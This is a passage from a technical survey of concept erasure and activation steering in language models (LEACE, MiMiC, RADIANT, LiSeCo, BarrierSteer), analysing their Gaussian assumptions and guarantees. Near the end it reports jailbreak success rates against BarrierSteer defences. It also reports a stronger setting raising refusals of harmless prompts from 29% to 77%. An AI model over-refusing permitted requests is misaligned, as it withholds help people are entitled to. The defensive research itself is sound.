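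The rest of the model can also use a difference in variance. Many networks contain units that set negative values to zero. In this example, the average output of such a unit is 0.40 for non-toxic activations and 0.80 for toxic ones, so the class means differ again and a linear predictor can recover the label. Guardedness at one layer therefore does not carry over to the next. To erase a concept from a whole model, *LEACE* fits one eraser per layer in order, each on activations already changed by the earlier erasers.

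Equal variances do not solve the problem if the shapes differ, as in the earlier example where non-toxic activations are $\pm1$ with equal probability and toxic ones follow a standard Gaussian. The classifier in that example checked for exactly $\pm1$, but it could instead label an activation as non-toxic whenever its absolute value is between 0.9 and 1.1. It would then label every non-toxic activation correctly and mislabel only about 10% of the toxic ones. The two distributions have the same first three moments, but the fourth is 1 for non-toxic activations and 3 for toxic ones.

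### Steering by matching two moments

Erasure edits every activation, whereas Singh and colleagues steer by editing only the toxic ones. They prove that the smallest affine edit that gives toxic activations the non-toxic mean is the plain shift $x + \mu_0 - \mu_1$. In fact no edit $T$ of any kind can do better, because

$$\mathbb{E}\|T(X)-X\|^2 \ge \|\mathbb{E}[T(X)-X]\|^2 = \|\mu_0-\mu_1\|^2,$$

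and the shift achieves equality. Adding a difference of means is therefore optimal in this sense for any distribution with finite variance.

A shift leaves the covariance as it was. If toxic activations have mean 3 and variance 4, and non-toxic ones have mean 0 and variance 1, subtracting 3 produces the example above with variances 1 and 4. Singh and colleagues therefore also derive a map that matches the covariance, which they call MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals":

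$$T(x) = \mu_0 + A(x-\mu_1), \qquad A = \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}.$$

In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$. In the example, the map is $(x-3)/2$, and the mean squared edit rises from 9 to 10.

Their printed proof wrongly states that the covariance constraint alone determines $A$. In one dimension, $-\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ also gives the right variance, but it flips every activation to the other side of the mean, which is a much larger edit. The proposition is still correct, and it follows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while moving points as little as possible on average.

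The cost here is the mean squared distance that activations move. Its minimum over all ways of pairing the two distributions is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. For two Gaussians, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give the standard formula

$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_0-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),$$

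and the map that achieves this minimum is $T$.

The expected squared distance between two random vectors depends only on their means, their covariances and the covariance between them, so part of the Gaussian result holds for every distribution. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) builds on a known theorem that the Gaussian formula is a lower bound on the transport cost between any two distributions with the given means and covariances. The map $T$ attains this bound whatever the shape of the distributions, so it matches the means and covariances with the lowest possible transport cost.

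However, $T$ moves the whole toxic distribution onto the non-toxic one only if the two differ by exactly this map. Two Gaussians always do, as do two multivariate $t$ distributions with the same degrees of freedom. In the example with the coin and the Gaussian, the means and covariances already match, so $T$ leaves every activation unchanged even though a simple rule separates the classes perfectly.

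Singh and colleagues also prove, for all distributions, that after MiMiC the average squared distance between two toxic activations equals that between a toxic and a non-toxic one. This again follows from equal means and covariances. The result need not apply to close neighbours. In the coin example, every type of pair has an average squared distance of 2, but the nearest neighbours of a coin value are other coin values.

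In their experiments, close neighbours did mix after they edited the vectors of short biographies so that men's matched women's. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours then shared its gender, as expected by chance in a dataset with 52% men.

They also trained linear classifiers to predict each person's profession from the edited vectors. For BERT vectors, the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions was 0.155 before editing, and accuracy was 79.9%. Equalizing the means reduced the gap to 0.141 and accuracy to 79.7%. Equalizing the covariances as well reduced the gap to 0.093 and accuracy to 78.5%. Linear guardedness does not rule out such a gap, because it requires equal means over all biographies but not within each profession.

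### Plain shifts and clusters

When the two covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity matrix and $T$ is a plain shift. Abdullaev and colleagues use this to explain the assumption behind difference-of-means steering, which transports one Gaussian onto another only if their covariances are equal. The distributions again don't need to be Gaussian, since a shift works for any two distributions that are shifted copies of each other.

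Activations for one concept can form several clusters, and a single shift may then suit none of them. Abdullaev and colleagues model each class as a mixture of Gaussians, with cluster centres $a_i$ for the activations they want to change and $b_j$ for the target class. A small transport problem determines how much of cluster $i$ should go to cluster $j$, which gives weights $P_{ij}$. Their method, CHaRS, then moves each activation by a weighted average of the shifts between centres:

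$$\hat T(x) = x + \sum_{i,j} \frac{P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)}{\sum_{p,q}P_{pq}\,k(x,a_p)}\,(b_j-a_i), \qquad k(x,a) = e^{-\|x-a\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The kernel $k$ gives more weight to clusters near $x$, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly this weight falls off with distance.

This map does not generally turn one mixture into the other. Suppose half of a cluster at 0 should go to a target cluster at $-5$ and half to one at $5$. The two shifts cancel, so the activations stay at 0, where the target class has none. CHaRS also assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances, and it finds the clusters with a standard clustering algorithm instead of fitting the mixture. The Gaussian theory therefore motivates CHaRS but does not guarantee its results, although CHaRS produced more jailbreaks than a single shift.

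### Quadratic erasure and the information it can add

Quirke and Belrose extend the theorem about means to polynomial predictors. They show that no polynomial of degree $N$ or less can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same moments up to order $N$. For $N=1$ this is LEACE's condition that the class means match, and for $N=2$ the covariances must match too. In the example with the coin and the Gaussian, the condition holds up to $N=3$ and fails at $N=4$. If every class is Gaussian, matching means and covariances makes the classes' distributions identical, so no predictor of any kind can beat a constant guess.

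Their eraser for $N=2$, called QLEACE, moves every class to a common mean and covariance. The common mean is the average of the class means, weighted by the classes' frequencies $\lambda_i$. The common covariance $S$ that makes the edits smallest solves

$$S = \sum_i \lambda_i\left(S^{1/2}\Sigma_i S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

In one dimension, the common standard deviation is the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. It is 1.5 in the example with variances 1 and 4, so QLEACE multiplies non-toxic activations by 1.5 and toxic ones by 0.75. These maps are optimal transport maps between Gaussians, but Quirke and Belrose prove that they minimise the mean squared edit for any class distributions with invertible covariances.

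QLEACE uses the label to choose which map to apply, and the edited activation can reveal that choice. Suppose toxic activations are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, while non-toxic ones are 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier is right 87.5% of the time before editing, because a value of $\pm1$ could come from either class. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so QLEACE multiplies toxic activations by 0.75 and non-toxic ones by 1.5. The means and variances now match, but toxic activations are $\pm0.75$ and non-toxic ones are 0 or $\pm1.5$, so a nonlinear classifier can be right every time.

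Quirke and Belrose observed this effect, which they call backfiring, when they trained image classifiers on edited images. QLEACE generally slowed learning in simple feedforward networks more than LEACE did. Two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2, also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Some small feedforward networks showed the effect too. The experiments did not include language models, but MiMiC also applies its map to only one class, so its edits could mark that class in the same way.

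An edit that does not use the label cannot add information about it, so Quirke and Belrose also tested a version that applies the same map to every image. This version applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most, but it leaves some of the second-order information in place. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, perhaps because removing high-variance directions made the images easier to learn from. They conclude that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable and that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn.

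### The cost of removing all information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies edits that leave no information about the label for any classifier to use. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the activation $X$, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average number still needed once the label $Z$ is known. The mutual information $I(X';X)$ is the number of bits that the edited activation $X'$ retains about the original. The analysis assumes that the eraser sees only the activation, that there are finitely many possible activations, and that each belongs to only one class, which means the activation determines the label.

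If $X'$ contains no information about the label, then

$$I(X';X) = I(X';X\mid Z) \le H(X\mid Z).$$

Erasing the label completely therefore loses at least $H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$ bits, which under these assumptions equals the entropy of the label. For a yes-or-no label such as toxicity, this is at most one bit. An eraser that retains $k$ bits more than $H(X\mid Z)$ leaves at least $k$ bits of information about the label.

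An eraser can easily reach the limit when the two classes have the same list of probabilities. For example, if there are two toxic and two non-toxic activations, all equally likely, the eraser can map one activation from each class to one output and the remaining two to another. The output then contains no information about toxicity and retains one of the original two bits.

When the probabilities differ, the paper uses random edits to give every class the same output distribution. It concludes that the limit cannot be reached in this case, but its argument applies only to edits that always send the same activation to the same output. For example, suppose the two classes are equally common, the two toxic activations are equally likely, and the two non-toxic ones have probabilities of 90% and 10% within their class. The limit is then 0.73 bits. The paper's method can use the toxic class's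 own distribution as the common target, which retains 0.55 bits.

An eraser with three outputs reaches the limit. It sends the first toxic activation to output 1, and the second to output 2 with probability 4/5 or output 3 with probability 1/5. It sends the common non-toxic activation to output 1 with probability 5/9 or output 2 with probability 4/9, and the rare one to output 3. Both classes then produce outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so the output contains no information about the label. Someone who knew the label could recover the original activation exactly from the output, so the edit loses no other information.

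The proof allows any output to stand for any activation, however far apart they are, so later layers may be unable to use the information even though its bits are retained. Optimal transport instead keeps edits small, without regard to how many bits are retained.

Zero information is also an extremely strict standard. A language model with a limited input length has finitely many possible activations, and LEACE removes only one of their thousands of dimensions for a yes-or-no concept. If different activations stay different after the edit, an enormous lookup table could recover every label it could recover from the original activations. LEACE would then have erased no information about the concept, even if no practical probe could find it.

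Perfect erasure also requires knowing the distribution of activations within each class. On real data, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* had to estimate these distributions from samples, so its guarantee was no longer exact. In tests on word vectors and on embeddings from an OpenAI model, its method left less information about the concept than the other methods it tried. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless we know in detail how the data are generated, no efficient method can stop every nonlinear classifier from predicting a concept without destroying other information. In the worst case, the activations could encode the label like an encrypted message that no efficient method could read.

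## Proofs that steering succeeds with a stated probability

Nguyen and colleagues' method, RADIANT, looks for the smallest edit after which a probe classifies at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the edited activations as desirable. They used it mainly to make models answer questions truthfully, so "desirable" usually means truthful here. Matching means and covariances brings toxic and non-toxic activations closer together but sets no target for how many toxic activations a probe then classifies as harmless. The Gaussian assumption turns RADIANT's target into a constraint that standard software can handle.

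### Probes, votes and edits

RADIANT first trains a linear probe on every attention head. The training minimises a smooth version of the false positive rate plus a multiple of the false negative rate, instead of cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In most experiments the multiple was 2.5, so missing an untruthful answer counted 2.5 times as much as flagging a truthful one. This made the probes much more likely to flag answers as untruthful. In Meta's Llama-7B, they missed almost no untruthful answers in the validation data, but on average they also flagged 78% of the truthful ones.

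A layer then flags a text if enough of its heads flag it. RADIANT uses only the layer that flags texts most reliably, and edits a head's activation when both the head and the layer flag the text. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), edits heads across many layers, so each edit changes the inputs to probes in later layers. RADIANT avoids this by editing only one layer.

Each edit is an affine map $a \mapsto Ga + g$. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the training activations that a head's probe flags. They then look for a new mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that minimise

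$$\|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2 + \|\Sigma^{1/2}-\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\theta^\top a' + \vartheta < 0) \ge 1-\gamma,$$

where $a'$ is the edited activation and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A requirement of this kind, that a condition hold with at least a stated probability, is called a chance constraint. Once the program has found $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the matrix $G$ follows from the same formula as in MiMiC, which takes its target moments from the desirable activations instead.

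### Where the proof uses the Gaussian

The edited score has mean $\theta^\top\mu+\vartheta$ and standard deviation $\|\Sigma^{1/2}\theta\|$. If it is Gaussian, the earlier formula for a probe's score shows that it falls below zero with probability at least $1-\gamma$ exactly when

$$\vartheta + \theta^\top\mu + \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}\theta\| \le 0 .$$

The mean score must therefore lie at least $\Gamma = \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)$ standard deviations below the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues use the same constraint in their proof, writing the standard deviation as $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$. For $\gamma$ below one half, $\Gamma$ is positive, which makes the constraint convex in $\mu$ and $S = \Sigma^{1/2}$. The problem is then a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Solving it took about 50 seconds per head.

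The proof assumes that the full distribution of activations is Gaussian, but it uses this assumption only for one number per activation, the edited score. If that score is close to Gaussian, the stated probability is nearly right, even if the activations are far from Gaussian in other directions. The edited score is the original activation's projection onto $G\theta$ plus a constant, and $G\theta$ generally points in a different direction from $\theta$. Histograms of the probe's original scores or of single coordinates therefore cannot establish whether the guarantee holds.

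The stated probability can be checked directly by editing held-out activations and counting how many cross the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues report no such count and no normality test in the paper or its appendices. In one appendix, they justify the probe's unusual loss by saying that outliers often occur in the activations of deep layers, which fits poorly with a Gaussian.

### Why the edit needs a minimum spread

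An edit can satisfy the constraint by moving the mean score away from the boundary or by shrinking the spread of the scores. Shrinking the spread adds so little to the program's objective that the optimal edit generally reduces it to zero. In one dimension, suppose the boundary is at zero and the flagged scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If $\Gamma m \ge s$, the optimal edit gives every score the value 0. In a head with many coordinates, the optimality conditions show that the scores collapse in the same way whenever $\Gamma m \ge 2s$. Flagged scores are never negative, so their mean is rarely small compared with their standard deviation, and even the $\Gamma$ of 1.64 for a 95% guarantee is usually large enough to cause the collapse.

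This collapsed solution does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, because every edited activation has the same score. It also fails the original requirement, because RADIANT's rule labels a score of exactly zero as undesirable. The step from the probability to the formula is invalid when the standard deviation is zero. A slightly larger push would satisfy the requirement.

Nguyen and colleagues mention the danger of a collapse and recommend a further constraint, $S \succeq \hat\Sigma_0^{1/2}$, which sets a minimum spread based on $\hat\Sigma_0$, the covariance of the desirable activations. In one dimension, if the desirable scores have standard deviation $s_0$ and $\Gamma m \ge s$, the best edit gives the flagged scores standard deviation $s_0$ and mean $-\Gamma s_0$, so the mean's distance past the boundary is proportional to $\Gamma$.

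The experiments probably used the floor, because without it $\Gamma = 5$ and $\Gamma = 15$ would normally produce the same edit, and the measured results differ a great deal.

### A Gaussian fitted to selected activations

RADIANT fits its Gaussian only to activations that the probe has flagged, which all lie on one side of the probe's boundary. A Gaussian with any spread in the probe's direction has some probability on both sides, so the flagged activations cannot be exactly Gaussian, even if the head's activations were exactly Gaussian before selection.

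Suppose a head's scores follow a standard Gaussian centred on the boundary. The flagged half has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.60, and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 9% of its probability on the unflagged side of the boundary. If the edit only shifts and rescales the scores, they keep the shape of half a bell curve, with the long tail pointing back towards the boundary. An edit designed for a 5% failure rate then fails 7.4% of the time, and one designed for 1% fails 2.8%.

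The cautious probes in Llama-7B flag most activations, so their selection cuts off less. If it removes only the lowest tenth of a Gaussian, the nominal 5% becomes 6.3%. Selection alone is therefore a modest source of error at ordinary tolerances. The mix of classes may be a bigger concern. The flagged set contains most of the truthful answers as well as the untruthful ones, so it can have two clusters even if each class is Gaussian.

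RADIANT also edits activations from a different population than the one it was fitted to. It estimates the moments for each head from all the training texts that head flags, but it edits only when the layer's vote agrees. The training texts are complete question-answer pairs, while during generation the answer is unfinished.

The tolerance $\gamma$ also applies to each head separately, and the theorem gives no bound for the layer as a whole. Suppose a layer has 32 heads and flags a text when at least 11 of them flag it, as in one analysis of Llama-7B. If each head fails 5% of the time, then on average at most 1.6 heads still flag the text after the edit. By Markov's inequality, 11 or more heads still flag it at most 15% of the time, even if the heads tend to fail together.

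### A probability or a strength setting

Nguyen and colleagues tuned $\Gamma$ directly instead of choosing a tolerance $\gamma$. They tried values from 5 to 20 and kept the one with the best score on validation questions, usually 15. For a Gaussian, $\Gamma = 15$ corresponds to a failure rate of about $4\times10^{-51}$, which is too small for any experiment to check. The half bell curve from the earlier example would fail at a rate of about $8\times10^{-23}$, which is much higher but still negligible. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the same margin guarantees only that at most 1 activation in 226 fails, provided the moments are correct.

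Changing $\Gamma$ changes the strength of the edit, as the table shows for Llama-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Fine-tuned language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edit moved the model's next-token probabilities.

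| $\Gamma$ | Failure rate under a Gaussian | True answers (%) | Informative answers (%) | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 22.2 | 95.5 | 0.00 |
| 5 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 28.4 | 92.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | $8\times10^{-24}$ | 36.1 | 91.5 | 0.04 |
| 15 | $4\times10^{-51}$ | 44.5 | 90.8 | 0.07 |
| 20 | $3\times10^{-89}$ | 43.5 | 84.2 | 0.18 |

If the Gaussian figures were right, only 3 activations in 10 million would remain on the wrong side of the boundary at $\Gamma = 5$. Moving those across could not raise the share of true answers from 28% to 44%. The gain must come mostly from pushing activations further past the boundary, which is also how Nguyen and colleagues explain it. Above $\Gamma = 15$, the push starts to damage the answers.

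In the main result, RADIANT raised the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers from 21.15% to 40.36% in Llama-7B, compared with 26.52% for ITI. It also raised this product from 32.88% to 37.78% in Llama3-8B and from 51.87% to 63.68% in Llama2-chat-13B. In the toxicity test that Singh and colleagues used, RADIANT lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 0.39 to 0.27, slightly better than MiMiC's 0.29, and with more fluent text.

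These are good results for the method, but they do not test the stated probability, which concerns how the probe classifies edited activations. Even with a nominal failure rate of $4\times10^{-51}$, more than half of Llama-7B's answers were untrue. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the probes with cross-entropy instead, the combined score fell from 40.36% to 30.36%. The guarantee is the same for both sets of probes, so it can't explain the difference.

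### Guarantees for each activation instead of a population

A method can also make every individual activation satisfy the probe, instead of working with the population. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) does this with LiSeCo, a method that borrows from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a moving system within limits. LiSeCo treats the residual stream's passage through the layers as a trajectory. At each layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that the text is toxic. The control problem is to find the smallest total edit, in squared length summed over layers, that keeps this estimate at or below a threshold $p$ in every layer.

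The layers depend on one another, because an edit in one changes what the next receives. This makes the full problem too hard to solve exactly, so LiSeCo takes the layers one at a time. Write the probe's estimate as $\sigma(w^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ points towards toxicity. If the estimate exceeds $p$, the smallest edit that corrects it is

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x - \log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

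Otherwise, LiSeCo leaves the activation unchanged. The formula moves $x$ to the nearest point where the estimate equals $p$. Solving each layer separately may make the total edit larger than necessary, but it does not weaken the constraint, because LiSeCo computes each layer's edit from the activation that reaches that layer. When $p = \tfrac12$ and $w$ is an eigenvector of the covariance, RADIANT's collapsed solution is exactly this edit.

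The formula works for every activation, so LiSeCo needs no assumption about how activations are distributed. Its claimed guarantee "in probability" is therefore puzzling, because nothing in the result is random and the only probability is $p$, the probe's own output. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless expected $p$ to be an upper limit on the share of toxic texts. In their original abstract, they promised to steer the output into the allowed region, but in the NeurIPS abstract of *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, they promise only to steer trajectories away from undesired regions.

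For $p$ to limit the share of toxic texts, the probe would have to be well calibrated on edited activations, not just on ordinary text. Suppose 10% of the ordinary texts to which a probe assigns a probability of 0.1 are toxic. LiSeCo might take a text with an estimate of 0.95 and move its activation along $w$ until the estimate is 0.1. In every other direction, the activation would still be that of a text with an estimate of 0.95. If later layers also use information about toxicity from those directions, far more than 10% of such edited texts could turn out toxic.

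Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the linear probe with small neural networks, which allows a curved boundary. Their method, which has the same name as the paper, learns functions that are positive for activations from safe responses and negative for at least some of the functions when the response is unsafe. It combines them into a single barrier $B$ that is never higher than the lowest of them, so $B(h) \ge 0$ means that all are satisfied. When the activation $h_t$ of the current token violates the barrier, BarrierSteer compares it with the previous token's activation $h_{t-1}$ and finds the step $u$ closest to $h_t - h_{t-1}$ that satisfies

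$$\nabla B(h_t)^\top u + \alpha B(h_t) \ge 0 .$$

It then continues from $h_{t-1}+u$ instead of $h_t$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. The step has a closed formula and takes 2.4 milliseconds per token in a small model.

Suppose the barrier is linear and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the default. If the barrier's value was 5 at the previous token and is $-1$ now, the edit raises it to 5.01. If the value was $-10$ and is now $-1$, it is already rising fast enough to meet the condition, so BarrierSteer changes nothing and the activation stays on the unsafe side. Tran and colleagues therefore state that one step may not end inside the learned safe set.

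The theorem covers activations that move smoothly. An activation that starts inside the safe set stays there, and if it starts outside, its violation shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$ over time $t$. With the default $\alpha$, the guaranteed reduction over one token is only 1%. The theorem assumes nothing about how activations are distributed, but it assumes that a smooth path approximates the jump from one token's activation to the next. This approximation can fail when the barrier is curved and the jump is large, even if activations are Gaussian.

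### From a classifier's verdict to the text

The guarantees of RADIANT, LiSeCo and BarrierSteer all concern a learned classifier's output on an edited activation, so their value depends on how well that output predicts the text. Cheng and colleagues tested this link for LiSeCo by running a separate toxicity classifier on the generated text, using 25 to 37 prompts per model to which the unedited model had given toxic continuations. LiSeCo kept the probes' scores below $p$, as guaranteed, but Mistral was the only model in which $p$ also limited the share of texts that the separate classifier labelled toxic. Still, lower thresholds generally produced less toxic text.

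The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the outside scores was 0.38 in Mistral, 0.20 in Llama and 0.06 in Pythia. On held-out comments written by people, the order was reversed, with Pythia's probes the most accurate (89.6%) and Mistral's the least (86.0%). Three models with similar accuracies are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that a probe that is accurate on people's comments can be a poor guide to what a model writes.

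In a later version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues prove that control of the activations would carry over to the text if the probe's output equaled the final text's score for every possible activation, including those that no text produces. They acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold. For some concepts, the activations and the text are still closely linked. When they steered models from English to Spanish, an outside language classifier gave Llama's and Mistral's output an average probability of about 0.99 of being Spanish. Gemma's average was 0.91 on familiar kinds of text and 0.29 on prompts containing computer code. Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese.

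BarrierSteer's labels create another gap between latent safety and the safety of the text. An automatic classifier labels each complete response as safe or unsafe, and every token in an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, even those in a harmless opening phrase. Tran and colleagues write that "Latent safety is not identical to semantic safety" and that their method offers no worst-case guarantee for text.

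Their experiments support this. They trained the barriers on responses to nine kinds of jailbreak attack and tested them on harmful requests left out of the training data. In Gemma-2-9B, the success rate of these attacks fell from 19.5% to zero. An attack that adapts to the defended model still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%, with large variation between training runs. In Ministral-8B, the adaptive attack's success rate fell much further, from 74% to 20%. A larger $\alpha$ often improved the defence but had drawbacks similar to those of a large $\Gamma$. In Qwen2-1.5B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

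## Measurements of single coordinates: heavy tails, outlier dimensions and massive activations

RADIANT's stated probability is right only if a probe's score is close to Gaussian across texts. Many researchers have published histograms of activations, often because they need to know how large the values get in order to store models in fewer bits. They describe the distributions as anything from nearly Gaussian to extremely heavy-tailed, sometimes for the same model. Much of the disagreement is because they plotted different things.

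### Three histograms of the same activations

The activations of one layer can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. A coordinate histogram shows one column, the values of a single coordinate over many tokens. A vector histogram shows one row, all the coordinates of a single activation. A pooled histogram shows every number in the table. Authors call each of these "the activation distribution".

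The theorems about probes, erasure and steering concern how activations vary from text to text. A coordinate histogram shows this variation along one direction, but a vector histogram does not show it. Even if a model computed the same vector for every text, so that no coordinate varied, the vector histogram could still be a bell curve.

Pooling can create heavy tails by itself. Suppose every coordinate is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, but the coordinates have different variances. If $v$ is the variance of a randomly chosen coordinate, the excess kurtosis of the pooled values is

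$$\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{\mathbb{E}[v]^2} - 3 = 3\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v]^2},$$

which is positive unless all the variances are equal. If 1% of the coordinates have standard deviation 10 and the rest have standard deviation 1, the result is 73.5. This is the mixture from the introduction, except that the wide component now consists of certain coordinates instead of certain texts. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a single coordinate with standard deviation 20 is enough to raise the pooled excess kurtosis to about 97.

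Heavy tails in a pooled histogram can also arise because some tokens have larger activations than others. If the activations of 1% of tokens are ten times as large as the rest, the pooled histogram is exactly the same mixture as in the case of unequal coordinates. But now every coordinate's histogram has heavy tails too, and so does every probe's score. The Gaussian formulas fail in this case but hold for unequal coordinates, so a pooled histogram is not enough to tell whether they apply.

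Pooling can also hide departures from normality. Suppose each coordinate takes only two values, $+a$ and $-a$, with equal probability, and $a$ varies across coordinates like the absolute value of a Gaussian draw. The pooled histogram is then a bell curve, although no single coordinate is Gaussian.

### Histograms of pooled values

The values in GPT-2's residual stream, pooled over the tokens of a text, look close to Gaussian, with a few extreme values far outside the bell curve. However, distributions with heavier tails fit better. In small Pythia models, a logistic-type curve fits the pooled values best for 85% of the combinations of layer and text type. The logistic distribution resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails, which fall off exponentially, and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. In GPT-2 models, a $t$ distribution with few degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the logistic,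 fits best for 37% of the combinations.

Many of these histograms also have small extra peaks on both sides of the main one. Pooling Gaussian coordinates could produce all of these features, because unequal variances give heavy tails and a few means far from zero give extra peaks. None of these models has more than about a billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

To speed up language models by setting small activations to zero, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted values from four places in each of three layers of a larger model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*. They compared the plots with fitted curves by eye. The inputs to the attention and feed-forward parts looked roughly Gaussian. The intermediate states inside those parts looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, exponential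 tails and an excess kurtosis of 3.

The intermediate state of the attention part consists of the heads' outputs, which RADIANT edits. If a probe's score on a head had a Laplace distribution, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations would give a failure rate of 4.9%, close to the nominal 5%. At five standard deviations, the lowest setting Nguyen and colleagues tried, the rate would be about 1 in 2,400, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a Gaussian. However, a score adds up 128 coordinates, so it may be closer to Gaussian than any single coordinate.

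Liu and colleagues do not try to explain the shapes, but they remark that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian weight matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution. This effect is far too weak to explain the shapes, because the excess kurtosis with $n$ inputs is $6/n$, which is 3 for two inputs but only 0.0015 for 4,096. A more likely cause in the feed-forward part is that Llama takes two projections of the same vector, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. Even without the nonlinear function, the product would have an excess kurtosis of 6 if the two projections were independent Gaussians.

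In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) examined queries in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. An attention head compares a query vector with vectors for earlier tokens, called keys, to determine how much weight each token gets. In most models a query is a linear projection of the normalised residual stream, so its coordinates resemble probe scores. The histograms of queries looked clearly Gaussian, while those of the residual stream had a few extreme outliers. This is also a judgement from plots with fitted curves.

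Their method uses the assumption in a calculation that is sensitive to tails. To predict which keys future tokens will attend to, it computes the average of $e^Y$, where $Y$ is the match between a random query and a given key. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, this average is $e^{s^2/2}$. For a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, it is $1/(1-s^2/2)$. At a variance of 1, the Gaussian average is 1.65 and the Laplace average is 2. At a variance of 2, the Gaussian average is 2.72 and the Laplace average is infinite. However, the method only has to rank the keys, and Devoto and colleagues found that its predictions correlated strongly with the model's actual attention.

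*DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published kurtosis figures in this group, based on 1,000 activation samples from each of five Llama models. The excess kurtosis was 37 for Llama 3 70B, 44 for Llama 3 8B, 59 for Llama 2 13B, 88 for Llama 2 7B and 245 for Llama 2 70B. Each figure covers a whole model, so it almost certainly mixes many coordinates. Shao and colleagues model the values as Laplace, but a Laplace distribution has a kurtosis far below any of these figures, so it can describe the bulk of the values but not the outliers.

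They also report that activations become close to Gaussian after a rotation (multiplication by an orthogonal matrix). The rotation makes the values easier to store in a few bits, and a matching change to the weights keeps the model's output the same. This result does not support the Gaussian assumption in the theorems, because a random rotation spreads any fixed vector almost evenly over its coordinates, and in high dimensions the histogram of those coordinates is nearly Gaussian whatever the vector was. The large kurtosis figures therefore depend heavily on the choice of axes. A rotation cannot change whether the joint distribution over texts is Gaussian, because every projection of the rotated activations is also a projection of the original ones.

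### Gaussian vectors beside non-Gaussian hidden units

In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) trained a model similar to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 768 residual-stream coordinates. They recorded activation vectors at two token positions in eight texts, standardised each vector separately, and plotted histograms of the vectors' coordinates. The residual stream was close to Gaussian throughout training, but the 3,072 hidden units of the first feed-forward block became strongly non-Gaussian. The table gives the median excess kurtosis in the first layer.

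| Vector | Before training | After 4,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units, before the nonlinear function | 0.03 | 54.8 |
| Hidden units, after the nonlinear function | 3.09 | 138.1 |
| Output that the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the layer | 0.01 | −0.12 |

The first layer was exceptional. Over all twelve layers, the median for hidden units before the nonlinear function was only 0.51.

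Zhou and Bordelon also give a theoretical reason for the Gaussian residual stream. Rotating all the residual vectors and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Random Gaussian starting weights favour no direction, and some training methods preserve this symmetry, including the one they used, Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. The coordinates of an activation then behave like independent Gaussian draws if the network is very wide and the inner products between activations settle at fixed values.

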